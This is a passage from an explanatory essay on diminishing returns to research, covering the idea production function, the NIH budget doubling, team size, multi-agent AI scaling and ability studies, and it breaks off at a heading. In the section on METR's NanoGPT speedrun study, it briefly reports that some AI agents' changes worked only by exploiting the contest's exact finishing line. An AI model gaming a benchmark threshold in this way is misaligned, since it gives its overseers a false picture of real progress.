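The next table applies this formula to values of β from the working paper, which assumes that λ is 1. Each crop has two values because Bloom and colleagues measured research on it in two ways.

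| Field | Years for research productivity to halve | β | Eventual level after doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| Company sales | 6 | 1.1 | 1.88 times |
| Whole American economy | 13 | 3.4 | 1.23 times |
| Wheat | 11 or 21 | 6.8 or 3.7 | 1.11 or 1.21 times |
| Corn | 7 or 11 | 7.2 or 4.5 | 1.10 or 1.17 times |

The value of β for the whole economy seems to have changed slightly before publication. In a study of software, the research institute Epoch AI quotes a figure from the 2020 article that corresponds to a β of about 3.1, which would make the eventual gain 25 per cent instead of 23.

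Research productivity fell slightly faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet extra research on chips has by far the larger effect. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 per cent, and dividing 7 by 35 gives the β of 0.2. Bloom and colleagues explain that each improvement made the next only a little harder, but the industry made an enormous number of improvements because demand for better chips was growing so quickly. A fall in research productivity can therefore mean that a field has attracted a great deal of effort and used it well.

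Most of the gap between the 32 times and the 25 per cent arises because transistor counts grow much faster than the productivity of an economy. In this model, a permanent doubling of research puts a field ahead by the time its research effort would otherwise have taken to double. American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years, so the country would reach each level of productivity about 16 years early. For chips the lead is about ten years, enough for five doublings at two years each, or 32 times as many transistors.

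Research takes up about 3 per cent of the economy, so doubling it would cost roughly another 3 per cent of output a year, and would eventually make output about a quarter higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain would be only 14 per cent after 16 years, and the extra researchers would have to be as good as the existing ones. The return would still be large, even though research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

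The same equation implies that if the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would continue, but the growth rate would halve in about 23 years. Bloom and colleagues compare the need to keep adding researchers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

### Disputes over what counts as an idea

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the result for chips depends on how one defines an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose more than 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number, because a year of progress now adds more transistors to a chip than a 1971 chip contained. The history of transistor counts fits both definitions equally well. Equitable Growth's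 *Should-Read*, a short blog post on the study, similarly asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

Bloom and colleagues had partly conceded this in the working paper, where they call their definition convenient and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Guzey and colleagues show that the title overstates the finding, but their criticism doesn't change the estimate of β. The choice of definition also doesn't change the predicted effect of adding researchers. With a β of 0.2, the equation already implies that each researcher adds more transistors than before but a smaller percentage, and that doubling the researchers still leads to 32 times as many transistors.

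For the whole economy, the choice of definition makes little difference. Productivity has only about tripled since the 1930s, so the absolute improvement per researcher has also fallen, by a factor of more than ten.

Guzey and colleagues' criticism weakens the medical results more. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues reply that anyone who picks the unit in which progress looks steady will find that research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. They recalculate the cancer figures assuming that each further year of life takes more ideas than the last, and find that research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Because the results depend so much on the unit, the working paper gives no β for medicine, and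 readers can't use it to predict the effect of doubling medical research.

They also call total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation. It rises, for example, when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, even if nobody invents anything. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their figures leave out foreign research, but they doubt that any reasonable correction would reverse the trend. Given a 41-fold fall, they are probably right about its direction. The value of β is much less certain. If research caused only half of the growth in productivity, β would be about twice as high, and doubling research would eventually raise productivity by about 11 per cent, which would still be worth more than the added research cost.

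Another dispute is over whether studies of single fields miss progress made in new ones. A study of gears or vacuum tubes might have found that progress was getting harder and missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues answer that figures for the whole economy include every new field and still show a steep decline in research productivity. Guzey and colleagues respond that, in that case, the studies of single fields are irrelevant to the general question. But for a laboratory that has to improve a particular product, the record of that product is the relevant one.

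Other explanations don't require ideas to get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving anything.

### Working in parallel

The calculations so far set λ at 1, which means that a thousand researchers who start today achieve a thousand times as much as one. In practice, researchers partly repeat each other's work, and a second copy of a discovery adds nothing. Economists can learn very little about the size of this loss from the historical record. When growth is steady and research effort rises at a steady rate, growth equals λ/β times the growth of effort, so they can estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately.

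For example, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits American history exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. In both cases, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent, because the eventual gain depends only on the ratio of λ to β. But the country would take 16 years to achieve about half of that gain in the first case and 32 years in the second. The difference would be much greater if AI suddenly provided a thousand times as many researchers. Growth would at first be 1,000 times as fast with a λ of 1, about 32 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and about 8 times as fast with a λ of 0.3.

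Other causes are just as hard to separate in a time series. As the number of researchers grew, they also got better computers and instruments, and companies hired more of them partly because earlier research had succeeded. Researchers' ability also didn't change enough over these decades to show what much more capable researchers would have achieved. The records cover the quantity of research, so applying them to better thinking requires assuming that one better researcher equals some number of ordinary ones.

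Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks that a constant λ is itself implausible. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. In the usual equation, enough engineers could do it. In reality, they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of engineers could do all of these steps at once. (Greenblatt and Lifland make a similar assumption when they lower the elasticity as their imaginary company grows.)

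He proposes that useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Examples would be an accurate simulator of the production line, which engineers could use to test many changes at once, and software that lets many AI agents work on one project.

In Trammell's model, what happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast this technology improves.

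- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, it never holds anything back, and the usual predictions stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, the other limit hardly mattered during the period the long-run records cover, and economists cannot estimate it from those records. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly argues that nobody can use historical growth rates to predict when it will happen.

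AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the earlier ones know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he thinks developers could eventually make AI systems more varied than human teams.

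### Returns to software research

Estimates of λ/β for software matter because better AI software could do more research. If programmers make an AI system twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. The ratio λ/β measures this feedback, and the threshold is 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. Progress accelerates without any new chips if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

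Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the ratio for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of tests and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. The estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. At 0.83, doubling efficiency would lead to a further gain of 1.78 times and then to smaller ones, so progress would slow down. But the range also includes values above 1, at which progress would speed up.

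Epoch AI also looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and programs that solve two kinds of mathematical problem. The central estimates are all above 1, but none significantly. Each relies on a single average growth rate and measures effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Some of the data also describe the wrong kind of efficiency, because a method that trains a system with less computing power doesn't necessarily let more copies of it run on the same chips.

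Hardware improved at a similar rate throughout these years, which raises a more basic doubt about the estimates. Faster computers let programmers try ideas that previously needed too much computation, so some of the progress credited to programmers may be due to chips. In that case, software research would slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI therefore considers an explosion from software alone possible but not well supported. The ratio for software does appear to be much higher than for the American economy, which Epoch AI re-estimates at about 0.25, slightly below Bloom and colleagues' 0.32.

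### The NanoGPT speedrun

National statistics can't show how long a particular improvement took. The public record of the NanoGPT speedrun comes much closer for one small problem in AI research. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on the same eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pointed out in April that such contests allow AI agents to be compared with people on a task that resembles real AI research.

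In July, a longer analysis by METR (2026) described 82 successive training-time records set between May 2024 and April 2026. Training time fell from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speed-up. In the early records, each 1 per cent improvement cost about 200 dollars of labour, because contributors mostly imported techniques that others had already developed. From the 19th record on, each 1 per cent took about 16 hours of work, or 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour.

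This cost stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β close to zero. If the speedrun had behaved like Stockfish, the cost of each 1 per cent would have risen about 2.3-fold over the same range, assuming λ is 1. The two contributors METR interviewed agreed that improvements had not taken them longer to find. They said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that costs would stay this stable over a wider range.

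The estimates of human effort are rough. METR asked the two contributors how many hours they had spent on six records and had an AI model estimate the hours behind all 82. The model's estimates matched the contributors' poorly; for one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. To correct for this, METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, which gave 1,650 hours for the whole contest, worth about $250,000. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking not tied to any particular record, which METR left out. A moderate rise in the effort needed to find new ideas could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

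### What AI agents added to the speedrun

METR then gave six AI models the 78th record and let each spend up to 10,000 dollars over five days trying to improve it. Each agent had 32 chips for experiments, and these chips accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The largest improvements were about 1 per cent from GPT-5.5 and 1.5 per cent from Claude Opus 4.8. At the human rate, 10,000 dollars would have bought an improvement of about 4 per cent.

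METR summarises each agent with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was 3,300 dollars for Opus 4.8 and 2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people needed only 1,000 dollars for each 1 per cent of improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be 120 dollars, and if they needed 10,000 it would be 14,400. The comparison also somewhat understates the agents' relative value, because METR included their computing costs but left out those of the human contributors, which were modest.

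The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' ideas and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one", but described most of the work as fiddling with knobs. He would have rejected the changes that worked only by exploiting the contest's exact finishing line.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent that finds a 1 per cent improvement for less than a person would cost cannot simply be run again to get another 1 per cent. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. Suppose it can reach 30 per cent of the apples and each day picks half of those left within its reach. It picks 15 per cent of the whole crop on the first day, 7.5 per cent on the second, and never more than 30 per cent in total. A person is slower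 but can reach every apple. Two robots are therefore worth less than two people, even if one robot is worth as much as one person.

The idea production function describes the state of technology with a single number and treats extra research effort as equally useful whoever provides it. In the apple-picking model, it also matters which improvements remain. Running more copies of the same system brings sharply diminishing returns, while a more capable system can make improvements that no number of earlier copies could. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of AI to bring a jump in progress followed by a stall, after which people resume making progress at their old pace. They leave out the help that AI gives to human researchers, which could raise that pace, and they allow that progress could become self-reinforcing if each generation improved the next by enough.

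Earlier tests on other problems fit this pattern. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and twice as high when both had 32.

Cunningham and Shetty are less certain how difficult an improvement the agents can find. They estimate in one passage that what agents could find in March 2026 was worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month. The speedrun result is smaller than either estimate, since 1.5 per cent corresponds to about 24 hours of human work. This may be partly because METR's starting point already included some improvements by AI, so other agents had found a few of the easy ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* adds that METR did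 not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which came out after the models in the study.

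## What happened when people or money were added

The effect of extra research effort is easier to separate from that of other changes when money or people are added suddenly than in long-run records. In 1998, the United States set out to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion in 2003, or by 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Then it almost stopped growing, and by 2007 rising costs had reduced its real value by 11 per cent.

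### What the doubled budget bought

*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that the NIH made 47 per cent more awards in 2003 than in an average year from 1995 to 1998, and that the average grant was 23 per cent larger after inflation. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the extra spending. Researchers also sent in 43 per cent more applications, so their chance of success stayed at about 30 per cent.

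It is much less clear whether the money bought more science. In *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, Sachs counted papers by keyword in a large index and found no jump in American output. The number of American papers on neurons grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999 and by 3.6 per cent a year from 1999 to 2005, which would put output by 2005 about 4 per cent above the earlier trend. Output also rose in other countries, where budgets had not doubled. But keyword counts are crude, the number of journals in the index was growing, and counting papers doesn't measure their quality.

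Hur and colleagues studied postdocs, who have finished a doctorate and hold temporary research jobs, comparing those in biomedicine with those in other fields before and during the doubling. The extra money led biomedical postdocs to stay in their jobs about six months longer, but it did not significantly change the number of papers each published. American citizens stayed eight months longer and published no more, while foreigners with permanent residence published about 44 per cent more papers, although that estimate comes from a sample of only 492 people.

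If a laboratory hires a fifth more postdocs and each publishes as much as before, its total output rises by a fifth and returns haven't diminished. Postdocs' longer stays suggest a shortage of permanent jobs. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic posts, but Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s to find positions in academic research.

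### The speed of the rise and the stop after it

Freeman and Van Reenen put more blame on how the budget grew than on its final size. They argue that the cost of expanding research rises faster than the expansion itself, so opening five new laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If trained scientists are scarce, a sudden increase in funding may also raise their wages instead of the amount of research.

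They add that a country needs a certain number of working scientists, whereas a surge in spending mostly changes how many new ones it trains each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 scientists in five years, it must take on between 150 and 170 a year. After that it needs only 75, so more than half of the openings disappear just as the largest group of trainees starts looking for jobs. If the field spreads the same growth over 20 years, it never needs more than about 100 recruits a year. (The figures are invented, but Freeman and Van Reenen's model works this way.)

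Grant applications followed a similar pattern. These are their figures for new research grants, which exclude renewals.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at the first attempt | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |

The NIH made slightly more awards in 2006 than before its budget doubled, but the success rate was almost a third lower because researchers submitted 50 per cent more proposals. Some of these researchers were newcomers. Others feared having to close their laboratories, so they resubmitted rejected proposals or wrote extra ones, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals.

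The National Science Foundation, which funds most non-medical fields, hoped larger grants would reduce this paperwork. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised the average award by 72 per cent but the number of awards by only 13 per cent. Researchers responded by submitting 58 per cent more proposals.

Young scientists suffered most when the growth in funding stopped, although some of their difficulties began earlier. The average age at which a researcher first won a main NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005, a trend Freeman and Van Reenen don't attribute to the doubling. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, they wrote that the later decline largely undid the increase in funding, but by their own figures it reversed only about a quarter of the gain. Spending rose 66 per cent and then fell 11 per cent, which left it nearly 50 per cent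 higher in 2007 than in 1998.

So the field was in crisis even though it had far more money than ten years earlier, which supports Freeman and Van Reenen's view that the sudden stop in budget increases did harm. The evidence that a slower rise would have produced more science is weaker. It comes from a model and from studies of how companies adjust their research spending, because there was no gradual doubling of the NIH budget to compare with the rapid one. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the doubling may have led to more and better research than anyone has been able to measure.

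### One grant and a whole field

Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one is a fairer way to judge the effect of extra money than looking at national totals, which can't show what would have happened without it. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about 1.7 million dollars led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

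Jacob and Lefgren suggest that competition among funders explains the small effect, since a researcher who is denied an NIH grant can often find money elsewhere. Many also reapply to the NIH. In 1997, 45 per cent of new grants went to proposals that had been rejected at least once.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, compared research areas instead of individual scientists. An area combines a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer with cell signalling. Each committee scores proposals for one approach, and each NIH institute then funds the best-scoring proposals for its diseases until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's cut-off. If an area had four proposals in that group, they expected two to be funded. If three were funded, the area received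 extra funding for reasons that had little to do with its scientific promise.

An additional $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to five, though other methods gave estimates between 2.3 and 3.6. The study also tested whether companies cut back their own research when public money arrived. If they had cut back enough to offset the public money completely, the total number of private patents in the area would not have risen. At least half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH had meant to study.

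The average area received 41 million dollars and had about 25 related patents. The main estimate implies that doubling its funding would add about 11 patents, or 44 per cent. This shows that many of the patents would have existed without the funding. It doesn't show that returns diminish, because the estimate assumes that each 10 million dollars adds the same number of patents, however much funding the area already has.

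The small effect of one grant on its winner is compatible with the larger effect of funding on a field. Suppose Anna narrowly wins an NIH grant and Ben narrowly misses one. Ben gets money from a foundation instead, and after five years Anna has published 15 papers and he has published 14. The NIH grant appears to have produced one extra paper. But the foundation would otherwise have funded Carla, who had to abandon her project. Comparing Anna with Ben leaves out Carla's lost work and the patents that companies develop from Anna's results. A study of the whole field can capture both.

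Displacement of this kind can't explain the disappointing national counts of papers, because the doubling increased the total amount of money. The shortage of permanent posts is a better explanation, and delay is another for medical treatments. Even 20 years after the NIH awarded a grant, the chance that a patent on an approved drug cited the resulting research was below 5 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that funding leads to one patent on a drug in late trials or on the market for every 125 million dollars.

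Returns may also diminish within a single laboratory. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian researchers, cites a finding that the productivity of NIH-funded researchers levelled off once their funding passed about $700,000 a year. The Canadian researchers all had far smaller grants and showed no such plateau, but differences in funding accounted for at most 28 per cent of the differences in their impact. Even that figure may overstate the effect of money, since better researchers tend to win larger grants.

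### Soviet mathematicians and German chemists

When a field gains people rather than money, the result depends heavily on whether it has room for them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers with those who worked on other subjects.

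The Americans in the overlapping subjects published less, moved more often to lower-ranked universities and became less likely to write an outstanding paper. Some stopped publishing. The Soviet arrivals made up for the lost papers, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Mathematicians need little equipment, and nothing suggests that they had run out of theorems to prove. The more likely limit was the number of university posts and pages in leading journals, which did not grow to match the new supply of talent.

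Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found a very different result when they studied the effect of chemists who fled Nazi Germany. American inventors patented 31 per cent more in the émigrés' research fields than in the fields of other German chemists. The increase came mainly from inventors who were new to those fields, while established inventors did not become more productive.

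The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, since neither study found that the newcomers made established researchers more productive. The chemists brought knowledge that attracted other people to their fields, and there is no limit on how many people can patent, whereas a mathematics department has a fixed number of jobs. Some of the recruits may have left other branches of chemistry, in which case the gain for the country was smaller than 31 per cent. But the comparison suggests that new ideas are worth more where other people are free to work on them.

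### Brooks's law and the size of teams

Even with enough posts and money, people who work together have to keep each other informed. Brooks's explanation of why adding programmers delays a late project starts with the number of pairs in a team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 10 has 45 pairs and a team of 20 has 190.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and every pair has to talk for half an hour, which uses one hour of their combined working time.

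| People | Pairs | Hours of work available | Hours left after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 400 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 800 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 1,600 | 820 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 630 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 3,200 | 40 |

Going from 10 people to 20 increases useful work by 72 per cent. Beyond about 40 people the total falls, and at 80 talking takes up almost all the time. Real organisations avoid this by dividing the work so that most pairs never need to speak. If 20 people form two teams of 10 and only the leaders talk to each other, 91 pairs have to keep in touch instead of 190. How far this can go depends on how well the problem divides.

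Brooks also pointed out that only the people already doing the work can teach newcomers. Suppose four programmers have two months of work left and their manager hires four more. While the newcomers learn, they produce nothing and take up half of the original programmers' time. If learning takes one month, the project finishes about a week early. If it takes two months, the project finishes two weeks late. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and in this example whether it holds depends on when the new people arrive.

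Studies of open-source software have reached opposite conclusions about team size. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that output typically rose faster than the number of active developers, with an elasticity of about 4/3, so doubling the developers would multiply output by about 2.5. In *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. It seemed to fall more where developers increasingly edited each other's files, which suggests that coordination was the limit.

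The disagreement is partly about measurement. Sornette and his co-authors counted the changes that developers submitted. Scholtes and his co-authors measured how much code each change altered, and counted people as team members even in weeks when they did nothing. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Volunteers turn up when a project is exciting or a release is near, so the number of active developers and the output are both high in those weeks, even if neither causes the other.

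An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers set the size of each team. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) had 47 teams of 1 to 32 people map the damage from a disaster using messages posted online. People in teams worked less hard than people on their own, and some drifted to the easier parts of the job. But they collaborated more as the teams grew, and the largest teams did better than the same number of people working separately. The task suited large teams, since one person could sort messages while another checked locations. A large team debugging one program might not have done as well.

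### Adding AI agents instead of people

AI agents don't need salaries or university posts, but they still have to pass information to each other and check each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations. The agents in a team worked independently, took direction from a coordinator, communicated directly as equals, or combined a coordinator with direct communication. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a larger team had less to use.

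The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents could examine different parts of a company's accounts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. In web search, a team of agents that talked as equals did about 9 per cent better than a single agent. In a planning task where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, because the agents used part of their budget on messages and had too little left for reasoning.

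Kim and colleagues also estimated that independent agents amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold under a coordinator that could catch some of them. Adding agents tended to help little, or do harm, once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of a task set. That threshold comes from models available in 2025 and may not apply to later ones.

Because the budget was fixed, the experiment was more like splitting one salary among several workers than hiring extra staff. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let the budget grow instead. They had an AI model attempt the same real software faults repeatedly, with no communication between attempts. It fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts each, of which only one had to succeed. Returns diminished steeply, since 250 times as many attempts fixed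 only about 3.5 times as many faults, even though no effort went into coordination.

The attempts were useful because automatic tests could identify a repair that worked. On problems without such a test, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer or using another model to select one, and both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. The correct answer was often among the attempts, but these methods failed to select it.

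## What greater ability adds, among people and beyond them

Researchers study the effect of greater ability by comparing people who already differ, and checking whether the most able still achieve more than the very able. They can count extra workers and attempts, but they can't double someone's ability, and doubling an IQ score would be meaningless because the scale has no true zero. Several large studies have made this comparison, and their results seem at first to conflict.

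### Ability and earnings

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the later wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test they took when called up for military service. Over most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. Above about 60,000 euros a year, the average score stopped rising, at one standard deviation above the mean, or roughly the 84th percentile. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them. Ability also levelled off, though less sharply, in the most prestigious occupations. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between doctors, lawyers, judges, professors and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

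The result doesn't show that greater ability stops helping people at that point. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are brilliant. A brilliant worker has a 20 per cent chance of getting a well-paid job and anyone else has a 10 per cent chance, so 20 brilliant people and 90 others get one. If luck alone then decides which of these 110 rise to the very best jobs, brilliant people make up about 18 per cent of both the well paid and the very best paid. Ability appears to level off among the well paid, even though being brilliant doubles a worker's chance of reaching the very best jobs.

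Measuring the return to ability requires starting from people's scores and looking at their later earnings. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, did this for Finland, which also tested its conscripts. Average earnings rose with ability throughout the range, in nearly a straight line from the 15th percentile to the 90th and a little more steeply above that.

Terviö also repeated the Swedish comparison and found no plateau. Finnish men in the top percentile of earnings had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged only 8 percentiles above men at the 80th. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, which covers more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. In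 both countries the top percentile of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and ability rose most steeply near the top.

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. The Swedish study used a nine-point scale, which puts about the top 4 per cent of the population into a single band, but Terviö got almost the same curve with this scale as with much finer scores. He considers whether rich Swedes take more of their income as capital gains, or whether future top earners took the test less seriously in Sweden than in Finland, but he has no evidence for either idea. Two neighbouring countries show the opposite pattern, so the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for a general limit.

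Terviö found almost the same curve for a personality test that covers traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Scores on the personality and cognitive tests are only moderately correlated, at 0.41. So high earners tend to have more of several qualities, and if we compare people on cognitive ability alone, we may credit that ability with what the other qualities contributed.

### Achievement within the top one per cent

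The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, covers people of much higher ability. At age 12 or 13, nearly all of them scored close to full marks on ordinary school tests, which hid the differences between them. The researchers gave them the SAT, an American university entrance test meant for students four or five years older, and their scores were much more spread out.

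*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a study that divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent for their age, into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 per cent. The differences remained after researchers accounted for people's degrees and the quality of their universities. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They attribute the belief in such a threshold to tests that were too easy, samples that were too small, and follow-ups that ended before anyone had time to achieve much.

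The share of people who earn doctorates gives an idea of the size of the effect. Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* reports the following shares for separate groups of participants.

| Group | Share who earned a doctorate |
|---|---|
| United States population | 1% |
| About the top 1 in 200 at age 12 | 30% |
| About the top 1 in 10,000 at age 12 | 50% |

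Being in the top 1 in 200 for ability goes with a thirtyfold increase in the share of people who have doctorates, and being in the top 1 in 10,000 goes with a further increase of only two thirds. The second gain is still large, but it is proportionally much smaller, partly because a share that has reached 30 per cent can't rise another thirtyfold. Counting doctorates also leaves out any difference in how good the research was.

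Agarwal and Gaulé, in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), used a measure without that limit. They followed about 4,700 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in each country. Even in this group, who were probably among the ablest few in a million, each extra point out of a possible 42 was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematical papers and 4.5 per cent more citations in later life. If that rate holds over a wider range, someone who scored ten points more would publish nearly 30 per cent more papers and receive about 55 per cent more citations.

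Finnish data on inventors support the same conclusion. Terviö cites a study by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, who matched patents to the conscripts' test scores. About 7 per cent of the men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with under 1 per cent of those below the median.

### Why wages and discoveries give different answers

These findings are easier to reconcile given how little the groups overlap. The average top earner in Sweden scored around the 84th percentile, while everyone in the American study was above the 99th. A plateau among Swedish top earners is therefore very weak evidence about whether the best mathematician in a thousand differs from the best in a million.

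A wage depends on what an employer will pay, which may have little to do with how much more a person produces. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) starts from the claim that leading AI researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It explains the gap using the work of the economist Sherwin Rosen, who showed that tiny differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several lesser performers can't replace a better one. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by 0.12 seconds, or about 1 per cent, but few people remember who came second.

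Suppose an AI company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets a useful insight from each of three experiments, and a very good researcher gets one from each of two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights. The star may be worth many times the others' salary, though she finds only 50% more insights. So the high pay of AI researchers and the flat ability scores of Swedish top earners are both poor guides to how much results improve with better thinking. Papers, patents and citations are better measures, although luck and reputation also affect them.

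None of these studies shows that ability alone caused the achievements. High scores at 12 also got some participants into accelerated courses, and an Olympiad medal helps a student get into a good university. Agarwal and Gaulé found that opportunity matters a great deal. Contestants from poor countries later published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries who had the same scores, and received less than half as many citations.

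Selection also changes what separates the successful from the rest. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed 714 students from leading American graduate programmes in science and mathematics for 25 years. Those who became leaders in their fields differed from the others in their interests, values, personality and working hours. All 714 had been rigorously selected for ability, so other differences could matter more. Ability was plentiful in this group, but one of its complements, a willingness to work very long hours, was probably scarce.

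Ability also comes in several kinds. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who took tests of spatial reasoning as well as the SAT. Those who later obtained patents had been stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities had been stronger in verbal reasoning. An adviser with far greater verbal ability than any person might therefore add little to the design of an engine.

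### Doubling a chess engine's thinking time

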